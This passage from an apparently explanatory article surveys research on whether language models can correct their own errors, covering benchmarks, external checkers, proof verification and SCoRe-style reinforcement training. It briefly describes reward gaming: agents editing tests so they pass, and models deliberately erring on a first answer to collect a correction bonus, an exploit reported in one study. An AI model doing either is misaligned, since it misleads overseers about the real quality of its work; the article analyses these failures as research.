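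The same article mentions an experiment on economic theory by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University. Toda found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw, but that people still have to spot it first because AI can't yet do that reliably. Tyen and colleagues found the same division in 2023 with much easier material.

### The same error in two places

Nearly all of these tests have a model check text it didn't write, so success on them might not carry over to intrinsic self-correction, where the model checks its own text. OpenAI found that when its reviewer had less computation for reasoning, performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The two kinds of code may contain different bugs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

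Chat models receive text with labels that mark each part as the user's or the model's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same wrong answer under one label or the other and let the model continue. The model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its reply without correcting the claim when it appeared as the model's own answer.

Tsui tested 14 open models without long reasoning on three sets of errors. The first has trivial questions like this one, the second has GSM8K solutions with an inserted mistake, and the third has mistakes that models made when solving competition problems. The table gives the average percentage of cases where the models reached the right answer despite the error.

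| Errors | In the user's text | In the model's own text | In its own text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| Inserted into GSM8K solutions | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Real errors, competition problems | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

To summarize the gap, Tsui defines a "blind spot":

**blind spot = 1 − (success with the error in the model's text) / (success with the error in the user's text)**

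The average blind spot was 64.5%. This figure is the relative drop in a model's correction rate from errors in a user's text to errors in its own, so it doesn't show what share of its own errors a model misses. A model that corrects 80% of the errors in a user's text and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 75%, and so does a model that corrects 8% and 2%. Larger commercial models also had a blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in a user's text and 42.7% of those in its own.

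The models clearly had enough knowledge to correct most of these errors, so something else kept them from doing it. But the comparison changes both the apparent author of the text and the model's position in the conversation. A model that reads a user's message is starting a new reply, and pointing out a mistake is a natural way to begin one, whereas a model that has just written a complete answer can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these two factors and limits the claim to the text's role in the conversation. The usual self-critique procedure also gives the model a new turn and an explicit request to review, so the experiment measures whether models correct themselves unprompted and is weaker evidence of how well they do when asked.

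### Why one word helps

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Tsui's explanation is that ordinary training examples are polished answers without self-corrections. In the instruction datasets Tsui examined for non-reasoning models, the typical example contained no such words. In two of the three collections of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 and 170, respectively. The model seldom writes "Wait", even though it has learned what usually follows it.

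Tsui tested this explanation by training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On the GSM8K errors, its success rate rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own text, but fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's text. That fall also shrinks the blind spot, so the 76% figure somewhat overstates the improvement. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which fits the explanation, since reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers can also produce the habit of self-correction.

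Adding "Wait" is less useful in practice than on this benchmark, where every case contains an error. The benchmark can therefore measure how often the word leads a model to fix a wrong answer, but not how often it leads a model to spoil a right one. A person who adds "Wait" to every answer will also add it to right ones, and in earlier experiments, asking models to "find problems" spoiled many right answers this way.

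### Correction in the middle of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens (word fragments) of a solution, and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, inserted an error by changing a number, an operation or a phrase. The original model then continued from the altered text as if it had written all of it.

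In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal wage for overtime. The altered solution uses 1.5 and calculates a rate of $15. Llama 3.3 70B's continuation points out that the problem gives 1.2 and corrects the rate to $12.

Silver and colleagues call this behavior "robust" across models. The accuracy figures for GSM8K support that word only for DeepSeek's R1:

| Model | No inserted error | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
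|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |

Excluding R1, one small change lowered the models' scores by an average of 61.6 points. The disagreement with Tsui is therefore mostly about emphasis. Both found that models without reasoning training sometimes correct an error in their own text, but usually don't. QwQ's results suggest that self-correction can depend on style, since it recovered well after an opening in its own style but poorly after one written by another model.

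A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model noticed a mistake. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes between fixing an error inserted into a solution and reaching the right answer by bypassing the error without mentioning it. Models fixed the error in 27% of the altered solutions.

### Inserted errors are easier to notice

Silver and colleagues warn that their inserted errors may make the task "artificially simple", partly because another model wrote them. A language model tends to generate text to which it assigns a high probability, so its own mistakes were probable continuations when it wrote them, whereas another model's mistakes may stand out immediately. The researchers suggest that a more realistic experiment would insert wrong continuations to which the model itself assigns a high probability.

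The choice of problems matters too. Llama 3.3 70B solves 96% of GSM8K without inserted errors, so an inserted error is usually in a problem the model can solve. Its natural errors come from the other 4%, where the misunderstanding that caused the mistake is likely to persist when the model checks its work. Many inserted errors, like Eliza's overtime rate, also contradict a number in the question. A model can catch those by comparing the solution with the question, but that comparison won't reveal a bad plan carried out correctly.

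Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's work. Small models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Qwen 2.5 7B corrected 89.5% of the inserted GSM8K errors in a user's text, but only 12.5% of its own errors on GSM8K and MATH problems. The two sets differ in difficulty, but the gap is too large to use results with inserted errors to estimate how often models catch their own.

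Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors that these models had the knowledge to catch. The true figure may be even lower, because the model gets a second attempt and could sometimes succeed without noticing the error. Changing the label on the text did not lead the models to correct most of the remaining mistakes. In those cases, the models may also have lacked the knowledge to recognize the error, which is a different problem from being lenient toward their own actions.

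### Wavering answers

A model asked to review its answer has to respond even if it can't locate an error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, using ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek models on one simple task and three complex ones. They found that review made the models waver on both intermediate and final answers. A model that had found a definite mistake would have a reason to change its answer once and then keep the new one, so repeated switching suggests that the model is reacting to the request.

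On simple factual questions, Zhang and colleagues attribute failures to prompt bias, in which the wording of the review request sways the answer. On complex tasks, they describe errors that resemble human cognitive biases. They propose repeating the original question after the review request and fine-tuning the model on a few examples. Repeating the question adds no information about where the mistake is, so if it helps, the review setup must have caused some of the failures. Repetition can keep a model from abandoning a right answer, but the model still has to find an error before it can fix it.

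## What external checkers add

A model that reviews its own answer has to find mistakes using the same knowledge that produced them. An external checker can supply new information about the answer. If a model proposes 1 + 1 + 4 + 6 in the Game of 24 and a program returns 12, the model has a reliable fact about its answer. The model might also get 12 by rechecking the sum itself, but it could make an error, and nothing in its own text would show whether it had.

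The value of this information depends on the checker. The table lists the main kinds, from most to least reliable.

| Checker | What a pass means | How a wrong answer can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker or exact simulator | Every step follows the formal rules | The formal problem differs from the intended one |
| Test suite | The program works on the tested inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
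| Search results | A published page supports the claim | The page is wrong, outdated or about something else |
| Another model | The second model found no error | The second model has the same misconception, or overlooks the error |

### Planning puzzles with a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 instances each of the Game of 24, graph coloring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Graph coloring requires coloring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. Blocksworld requires planning how to restack blocks one at a time, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions. A short program can check any proposed answer to these puzzles without having the solution, so it is available in ordinary use, unlike an oracle label.

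The researchers first had GPT-4 critique and revise its own answers for up to 15 rounds. They then had a sound verifier, a program that never accepts a wrong answer, judge the answers instead. After rejecting an answer, the verifier reported that it was wrong and, in some runs, also identified the first error. Finally, they removed the feedback and kept sending GPT-4 the original question until the verifier accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

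| Puzzle | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier, "wrong" only | Verifier, first error | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique helped only in Blocksworld. In a separate test of judging graph colorings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct ones, which explains why it kept replacing right answers until no rounds were left. When it critiqued wrong colorings, it often cited connections that didn't exist.

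The resampling columns show that the content of the critiques contributed little on most of these puzzles. Fifteen fresh attempts did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback in graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, and 25 attempts did better than feedback in the Game of 24. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain came from having many guesses and a sound verifier to choose among them.

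Blocksworld is an exception that they play down in their summary. Naming the first error there raised the score from 60% to 87%, while 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. The message identified an action that couldn't be carried out and the condition it violated, so it pointed GPT-4 to the step that needed changing. The same kind of message didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 couldn't use it when the names were misleading.

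Resampling also has a limit. If a model solves a puzzle with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

If GPT-4 had a 5% chance of solving each Game of 24 puzzle on each try, it would solve 54% of them within 15 tries. It solved only 28%, which suggests that its chance was close to zero on many puzzles. Fresh attempts rarely solve those puzzles, so an accurate critique could help most there.

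Resampling also needs a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. When GPT-4 judged Game of 24 expressions, it accepted 10.4% of the wrong ones and rejected 20.7% of the right ones. At those rates, if only 5% of the proposed answers are right, about seven in ten of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

### A model that simulates the checker

A later result from Google DeepMind is much more favorable to self-critique. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, write a plan, check it and try again for up to ten rounds. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. It reached 89.3% when the model critiqued each plan five times and went with the majority verdict. With an external validator's verdict instead of the model's own, accuracy was only slightly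 higher, at 91.5%.

The critique prompt contained the rules of the puzzle and a procedure for checking each action. The model had to copy out the action's preconditions, verify that they held, and write down the state of the blocks afterward. In other words, it simulated the plan one step at a time, much as the validator does. Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt and measured the effect on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks:

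| Critique prompt | First plan | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and step-by-step procedure | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Procedure without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only an instruction to verify the plan by chain of thought | 56.1% | 57.5% |

With the last prompt, which resembles those in many early experiments, self-critique had almost no effect. The model made an average of 3.4 calls per problem, compared with 6.1 for the full prompt, so it accepted plans sooner. This is good evidence that some early failures came from vague instructions. The evidence applies to tasks with explicit rules, where someone can write the procedure before seeing any answer. Most questions about history or law have no such procedure.

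The main results don't include a comparison with independent plans generated using the same amount of compute. This is a weakness, but extra plans probably wouldn't explain the gain, because without a checker the model has no good way to choose among them. In the earlier GPT-4 experiments, taking the most common of 15 plans solved 42% of Blocksworld problems, against 40% for a single plan. A better first prompt could more plausibly have produced a similar gain. Bohnet and colleagues mention chain-of-thought planning only as a future extension, and writing out the state of the blocks might have helped the first plan too.

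The method also had some outside help in the 85.5% and 89.3% results, since its prompt included eight worked examples of critiques whose verdicts the researchers had checked against a validator. The examples seem to have made little difference, because a prompt without them did almost as well on the larger problems.

The model was a less reliable simulator on harder problems. On the test problems with three to seven blocks, self-critique raised accuracy from 57.2% to 79.5%, but accuracy reached 92.7% with the external validator. Most of the model's errors as a checker were accepting wrong plans. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained more than 20 points on the smaller problems, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

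### Search engines, interpreters and toxicity scores

Most questions don't have an exact simulator. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave models more ordinary tools. To check a factual answer, the model writes a search query, reads a short extract from the top Google result, and writes a critique and a new answer. For mathematics, it writes a program and sees the result or error message from a Python interpreter. For offensive text, it receives a score from Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier.

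The researchers also ran the same prompts without the tools, so that the model had to invent the evidence. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Task | First answer | Critique without tool | Critique with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
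| GSM8K, arithmetic | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| TabMWP, arithmetic with tables | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation (lower is better) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

Gou and colleagues emphasize the importance of tools, and their results on factual questions support this. The arithmetic results are less clear, because ChatGPT made most of its gains there without the interpreter. The interpreter returns a program's output but doesn't check whether the program answers the question, so a program that multiplies by the wrong number can still run without an error.

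The toxicity result needs a different caveat, because Perspective API both supplied the feedback and graded the final text. ChatGPT clearly used the feedback to lower its toxicity scores, but the improvement might have been smaller with a different evaluator.

Search also did better than resampling in one comparison. The researchers used the correct answers both to choose the best of several new attempts and to apply CRITIC only to wrong answers. With ChatGPT, CRITIC scored an average of 3.3 points higher across the three sets of questions, although resampling did better on TriviaQA. Search can add facts the model lacks, whereas resampling uses only what the model has already learned.

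The model could have searched before answering, and in another version it did. Checking those answers with CRITIC raised accuracy from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ and from 63.7% to 75.5% on TriviaQA, but lowered it slightly on HotpotQA. So checking sometimes improved accuracy even when the first draft had the same tool. Kamoi and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and that the bottleneck is producing the feedback.

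### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Programming allows a cleaner evaluation of the critique, because the same tests can check both repaired and new programs. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had a model write programs, ran them on tests, and returned the error messages. The model then explained each failure and wrote a repaired version. As a control, they ran an equal number of independent programs on the same tests.

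Repair gave modest gains that depended on how the researchers divided the samples between initial programs and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming challenges, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten initial programs and one repair of each than with 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse than with 22 independent programs. A varied set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, whereas many repairs of a bad program may all keep its basic plan. GPT-3.5 gained only slightly on the same problems, and only with many initial programs.

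Better feedback on failed programs led to more successful repairs. Olausson and colleagues collected feedback from 16 people on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, then had GPT-4 attempt repairs using either the human feedback or its own. Its repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with the human feedback. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. GPT-4's feedback was obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the human feedback in 7 of 80. Some of the human feedback expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did.

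This helps explain why critiques contributed so little in most of the planning puzzles. The content of a critique can matter a great deal, but only if it is accurate and the model can use it. An error message shows that the program failed, but the model still has to find the cause. In 2023, GPT-4 was much worse at this step, called error localization, than the people in this study.

Coding agents now use this procedure routinely. They edit a project, run its tests, read the failures and edit again. The 2023 results at equal compute don't transfer directly, because rewriting a short puzzle solution takes about as much compute as repairing it, while starting a large change again takes a lot. Real projects also rarely have tests for all their code. An agent can write more tests, but they may contain the same misunderstanding as its program, which is how Reflexion came to accept wrong solutions.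 A test suite gives independent evidence only if the agent can't change what counts as a pass. An agent that can edit the existing tests can make them pass without fixing anything.

### Intrinsic, external and trained methods on one benchmark

CorrectBench, the benchmark from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, compares all these approaches on common sense, mathematics and code. Its clearest comparison is between Reflexion with and without external tools, averaged over several models:

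| Benchmark | No correction | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

Chain-of-Verification, which uses no tools, scored 92.2% on GSM8K, higher than any of the external methods. But ordinary chain-of-thought prompting scored 92.0%, so the verification questions may have added almost nothing.

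The researchers also measured recovery and harm rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the harder benchmarks. Chain-of-Verification corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right ones wrong. RARR, which searches for evidence and edits the draft to match, corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. At those rates, Chain-of-Verification stops helping at an initial accuracy of about 84%, and RARR at about 91%. Search therefore extended the range of initial accuracy in which correction helps, mainly by changing fewer right answers to wrong ones.

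Other results from CorrectBench are harder to use. Each set has only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance. The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, where intrinsic methods appeared to add as much as 22 points. But the uncorrected models averaged 18.6% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so something other than weak reasoning, such as the answer format, probably lowered their scores.

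The comparison with fine-tuned methods is weaker still, because each method ran on a different model and the baseline is listed without one. SuperCorrect scored 84.3% on GSM8K using a model that specializes in mathematics, while DCoT scored 41.2% using the much older Llama 2 7B. The effect of training a model to correct itself therefore can't be separated from the effect of the model choice.

### Measuring how well models check themselves

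*Mind the Gap* measures a model's checking ability without having it revise anything. The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question, had the model judge every answer, and kept the ones it rated highly enough. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in accuracy:

**gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all the answers**

Suppose 64 of the 128 answers are right, and the model keeps 80, of which 52 are right. The kept answers are 65% accurate, compared with 50% for the full set, a gap of 15 points. The gap is zero for a model that approves everything and averages zero for one that approves answers at random.

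A model that is already 99% accurate can't have a gap of more than one point. The researchers therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement:

**relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all the answers)**

In the example, this is 15 points out of a possible 50, or 30%.

The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Qwen2 72B answered 41.5% of them correctly, and filtering by its own judgments changed accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. More surprisingly, filtering raised the largest Qwen2 model's accuracy on 4-by-4 Sudoku from 8.8% to about 26% but made no difference for the smaller models, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

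With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics problems. With some methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's initial training, but the absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with a stronger checker and shrank with a stronger generator, whose errors were harder to detect. In intrinsic self-correction, the same model generates and checks, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily gain more points from checking itself.

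Davidson and colleagues qualify the result on facts. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and found that the models could recognize a fact before they could recall it. This gap between recognition and recall closed in most models with further training and reopened when training moved on to other material. So the size of the gap depends on how often a model has encountered a fact, and an average over many questions can hide the gap.

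The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted the right score 80% of the time, and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. More reasoning didn't make it meaningfully better at giving or judging scores. But the tests supplied the wrong scores it judged, while *Mind the Gap* had models judge their own answers, which are probably harder to reject.

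When facts change, a model can learn the new answer without learning to reject the old one. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed both answers as correct. Such a model would approve its own draft even if it contained the old answer. A current search result could expose the error if the model gives it more weight than its memory.

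### Proofs checked by models and by programs

The checkers used for mathematical proofs range from highly reliable to unreliable. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a method that reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, a model checks it, and the proof goes back for repair. The prompt requires the solver to state first whether its solution is complete or partial, then give an outline that states every important intermediate result in full. This gives the checker definite claims to examine and lets the solver submit an unfinished proof without presenting it as finished.

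The checker is also a model, so it can approve a wrong proof. Repeating the check helps if its misses are random. If each check has a 20% chance of overlooking an error, five independent checks will all overlook it only about 0.03% of the time. But if the checker misses the error because it shares the misunderstanding behind it, five checks may be no better than one. Generating many candidate proofs then adds risk, because each wrong proof is another chance for a false approval.

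Formal proof checking removes that risk almost entirely. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of major open problems in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident the author was, so a model can try thousands of times, using the error messages as feedback, without making the accepted proof less trustworthy.

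The kernel checks the statement as written, which may not be the one people care about. Lean's standard subtraction for natural numbers gives 2 − 3 = 0, because the result must also be a natural number. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they intended. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, anything is provable about even prime numbers greater than 2, since there are none. Contradictions among a theorem's assumptions can be much harder to spot than in this example.

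Readers also have to confirm that the proof adds no new axioms and leaves no steps marked as unfinished. Lean can list both automatically, but it can't compare the formal statement with the original question, because the original is in ordinary language. That comparison usually requires reading far less text than the proof, but the definitions behind a short statement can be long, and a person or a model has to judge whether they mean the right thing.

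## 2024–2025: training models to correct themselves with reinforcement learning

A checker can also help during training. It scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The finished model then reviews its answers without the checker. Several groups tried this in 2024, after prompting had failed. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known method, SCoRe, developed at Google DeepMind.

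### Why imitating good corrections was not enough

The obvious way to teach correction is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. The model answered each problem, received a prompt that there "might be an error in the solution above", and answered again. From its attempts they built two kinds of training set:

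- **STaR**, adapted from a 2022 method for teaching reasoning, keeps only the cases in which the model corrected a wrong first answer.
- **Paired fine-tuning** joins a wrong answer to a right answer for the same problem, even if the model didn't write the right one as a correction.

They also made a version of each set with extra examples in which both answers were right. The table gives the results on 500 test problems. Figures are percentages of problems, except the change, which is in percentage points.

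| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Change | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

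Training with STaR made self-correction more harmful. All of its training examples started from a wrong answer, so the model had no examples of keeping a correct one. Adding such examples removed most of the changes from right to wrong, but it also halved the changes from wrong to right. With paired fine-tuning, the same addition stopped both kinds of change.

Kumar and colleagues found two causes. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the mistakes in the training data and the mistakes the model makes in use. Fine-tuning changes the model, so its new mistakes differ from the recorded ones. During paired fine-tuning, the model got better at correcting the recorded first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. In programming, paired fine-tuning likewise raised the model's success rate at repairing faulty programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the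 fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

The other cause is behavior collapse, in which the model learns to write the best first answer it can and then repeat it with few or no changes. After fine-tuning on either kind of dataset, the model often made no edits.

A fairly direct remedy for distribution shift is to train on-policy, on answers the model has just produced. Reinforcement learning does this by having the model write answers, scoring them with a program, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Kumar and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded only the second answer. Both answers improved, but the difference between them did not grow, and before long the model rarely changed its answer.

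The reward allowed this because a model can score equally well on the training problems by learning to find and fix its mistakes or by learning to answer correctly the first time and copy that answer. Copying is easier to learn, but it doesn't help when the first answer to a new problem is wrong. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) describes the same collapse in models that also process images. Successful corrections were rare during training, which left little to reinforce, so the researchers constructed more by pairing separately sampled answers.

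### Two stages of training

SCoRe trains one model to write both the first and second answers. Let *r*₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define *r*₂ the same way for the second answer. The basic goal is to maximize the average of *r*₁ + *r*₂ over the training problems. Kumar and colleagues train the model in two stages designed to make it less likely to copy its first answer as its second.

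In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty holds the first answer near what the original model would have written:

**maximize the average of r₂ − β₂ × D₁**

*D*₁ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is calculated by dividing the new model's probability for each of its first answers by the original model's, then averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero if the model's first answers have not changed. The constant β₂ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.1 for mathematics.

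The penalty limits how much the model can improve its first answers, which would be the easier way to increase its reward, so it has to write second answers that are better than the first. This stage also ensures that the model keeps producing wrong first answers to practice correcting.

The second stage trains both answers, and the second answer earns a bonus for progress:

**reward for the first answer = r₁**

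**reward for the second answer = r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)**

Kumar and colleagues set α to 10 and kept a weak penalty, weighted at 0.01, for moving away from the original model on either answer.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains a model to write the code behind a chart, separates the first answer from the revision in another way. Its first stage samples several revisions of the same first answer and trains the model only on the revisions. Because they all start from the same draft, differences in their scores come from the revisions rather than the first answer. A later stage trains the model on both answers together.

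### What the bonus pays for

With α at 10, the second answer earns the following rewards:

| First answer → second answer | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong → right | 1 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −10 |

A model that copies its first answer only ever gets the rewards in the top two rows, where the bonus is zero. If 60% of its first answers are right, copying earns 0.6 per problem with or without the bonus. Now suppose that it makes real revisions instead, which repair 5.8% of all answers and spoil 1.4%. Without the bonus, its average reward is 0.644, barely more than for copying. With the bonus, it is 1.084. In general:

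**advantage of revising over copying = (1 + α) × accuracy change**

The bonus therefore rewards an improvement made through revision eleven times as much as the same improvement made in the first answer and copied. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy raises the average second reward by 0.11 if it comes from revision, but by only 0.01 if the model improves its first answers and copies them.

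The bonus multiplies the change in accuracy but can't alter its sign, so a model whose revisions do more harm than good still gets more reward by copying its first answer. The untrained Gemini model, which lost 11.2 points when it revised, would get about 1.2 less reward per problem by revising than by copying. This may be one reason SCoRe works better when the first stage has already improved the revisions.

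A model can exploit such a bonus by getting the first answer wrong on purpose and then fixing it. If training added up the rewards for both answers, a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11, while two right answers would earn only 2. Kumar and colleagues avoid this by training each answer only on its own reward, so a deliberate mistake in the first answer just loses the model a point. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in the Microsoft Research study *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, report seeing this exploit with their own training code. Their method rewards the whole exchange, so they checked that the model's first answers had not become worse.

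### What the headline figure measures

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the test problems right on its first try and 64.4% on its second, a gain of 4.4 points. Most of the improvement in self-correction came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. These changes fell from 15.8% of all problems to 1.4%, while changes from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Before training, the model spoiled 30% of its right first answers and corrected about 10% of its wrong ones. After training, it spoiled about 2% and corrected 14.5%.

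One problem asks for the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, if *n* itself leaves a remainder of 2. The model correctly simplified the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but gave the remainder as 1. On its second try, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, which reduced the product to 24 and gave the right answer, 3. Kumar and colleagues noticed that the trained model was especially good at fixing calculations and often wrote out more steps the second time.

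The paper's abstract reports a 15.6% improvement. Self-correction lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, a difference of 15.6 points, so most of the improvement comes from eliminating the loss. The size of that loss depends on the prompt. With prompts in the style of Self-Refine, the untrained model lost only 1.0 point, which would make the improvement 5.4 points.

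For a user who only wants correct answers, the untrained model's first answers are a better baseline than its revised ones, because the user can skip a revision that lowers accuracy. SCoRe's final answers were 11.8 percentage points more accurate than those first answers. Of that gain, 7.4 points came from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

The ablations, in which Kumar and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time, include an even stricter comparison:

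| Version | First answer | Second answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single answers only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of the second stage | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% in one try. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher with two tries, a difference of 13 problems out of 500 that could be partly luck. The gain from revision itself is more certain, because the model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed only 7 correct ones to wrong. In the table, both the first stage and the bonus also seem to contribute, but each difference is only about ten problems.

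The results in programming were stronger. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on the MBPP problems and tested it on HumanEval, without showing it any test results. Revision raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%. Before this training, the model's first answers were slightly more accurate, at 53.7%, but revision added only 3.0 points.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with parallel sampling, using a budget of 32 solutions per problem. Voting among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each one and then voting raised it by 10.5. Revision therefore helped the trained model more than extra independent solutions did, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues had found for GPT-3.5 without such training. Over ten successive attempts, accuracy rose slightly after the second and then leveled off, though the training had covered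 only two.

### Who writes the better answer

*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), published two months before SCoRe, introduced RISE, which gives the model good revisions to learn from instead of leaving it to discover them as SCoRe does. The model makes several attempts at a problem. At each turn, either a stronger model writes a better answer or the model itself writes 16 candidates and a program picks the best. The model then learns to produce the better answer after its own earlier attempts. The training weights each answer in proportion to exp(*r*/τ), where *r* is the answer's reward and a smaller τ favors good answers more strongly. Qu and colleagues also adjust the rewards by the average for each problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.

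This method still trains by imitation, but the mistakes come from the current model and the researchers can collect new ones after each round, which reduces distribution shift. At test time, the model makes five attempts in a row, and the most common answer becomes the final one. The table compares this with choosing the most common of five independent answers on GSM8K.

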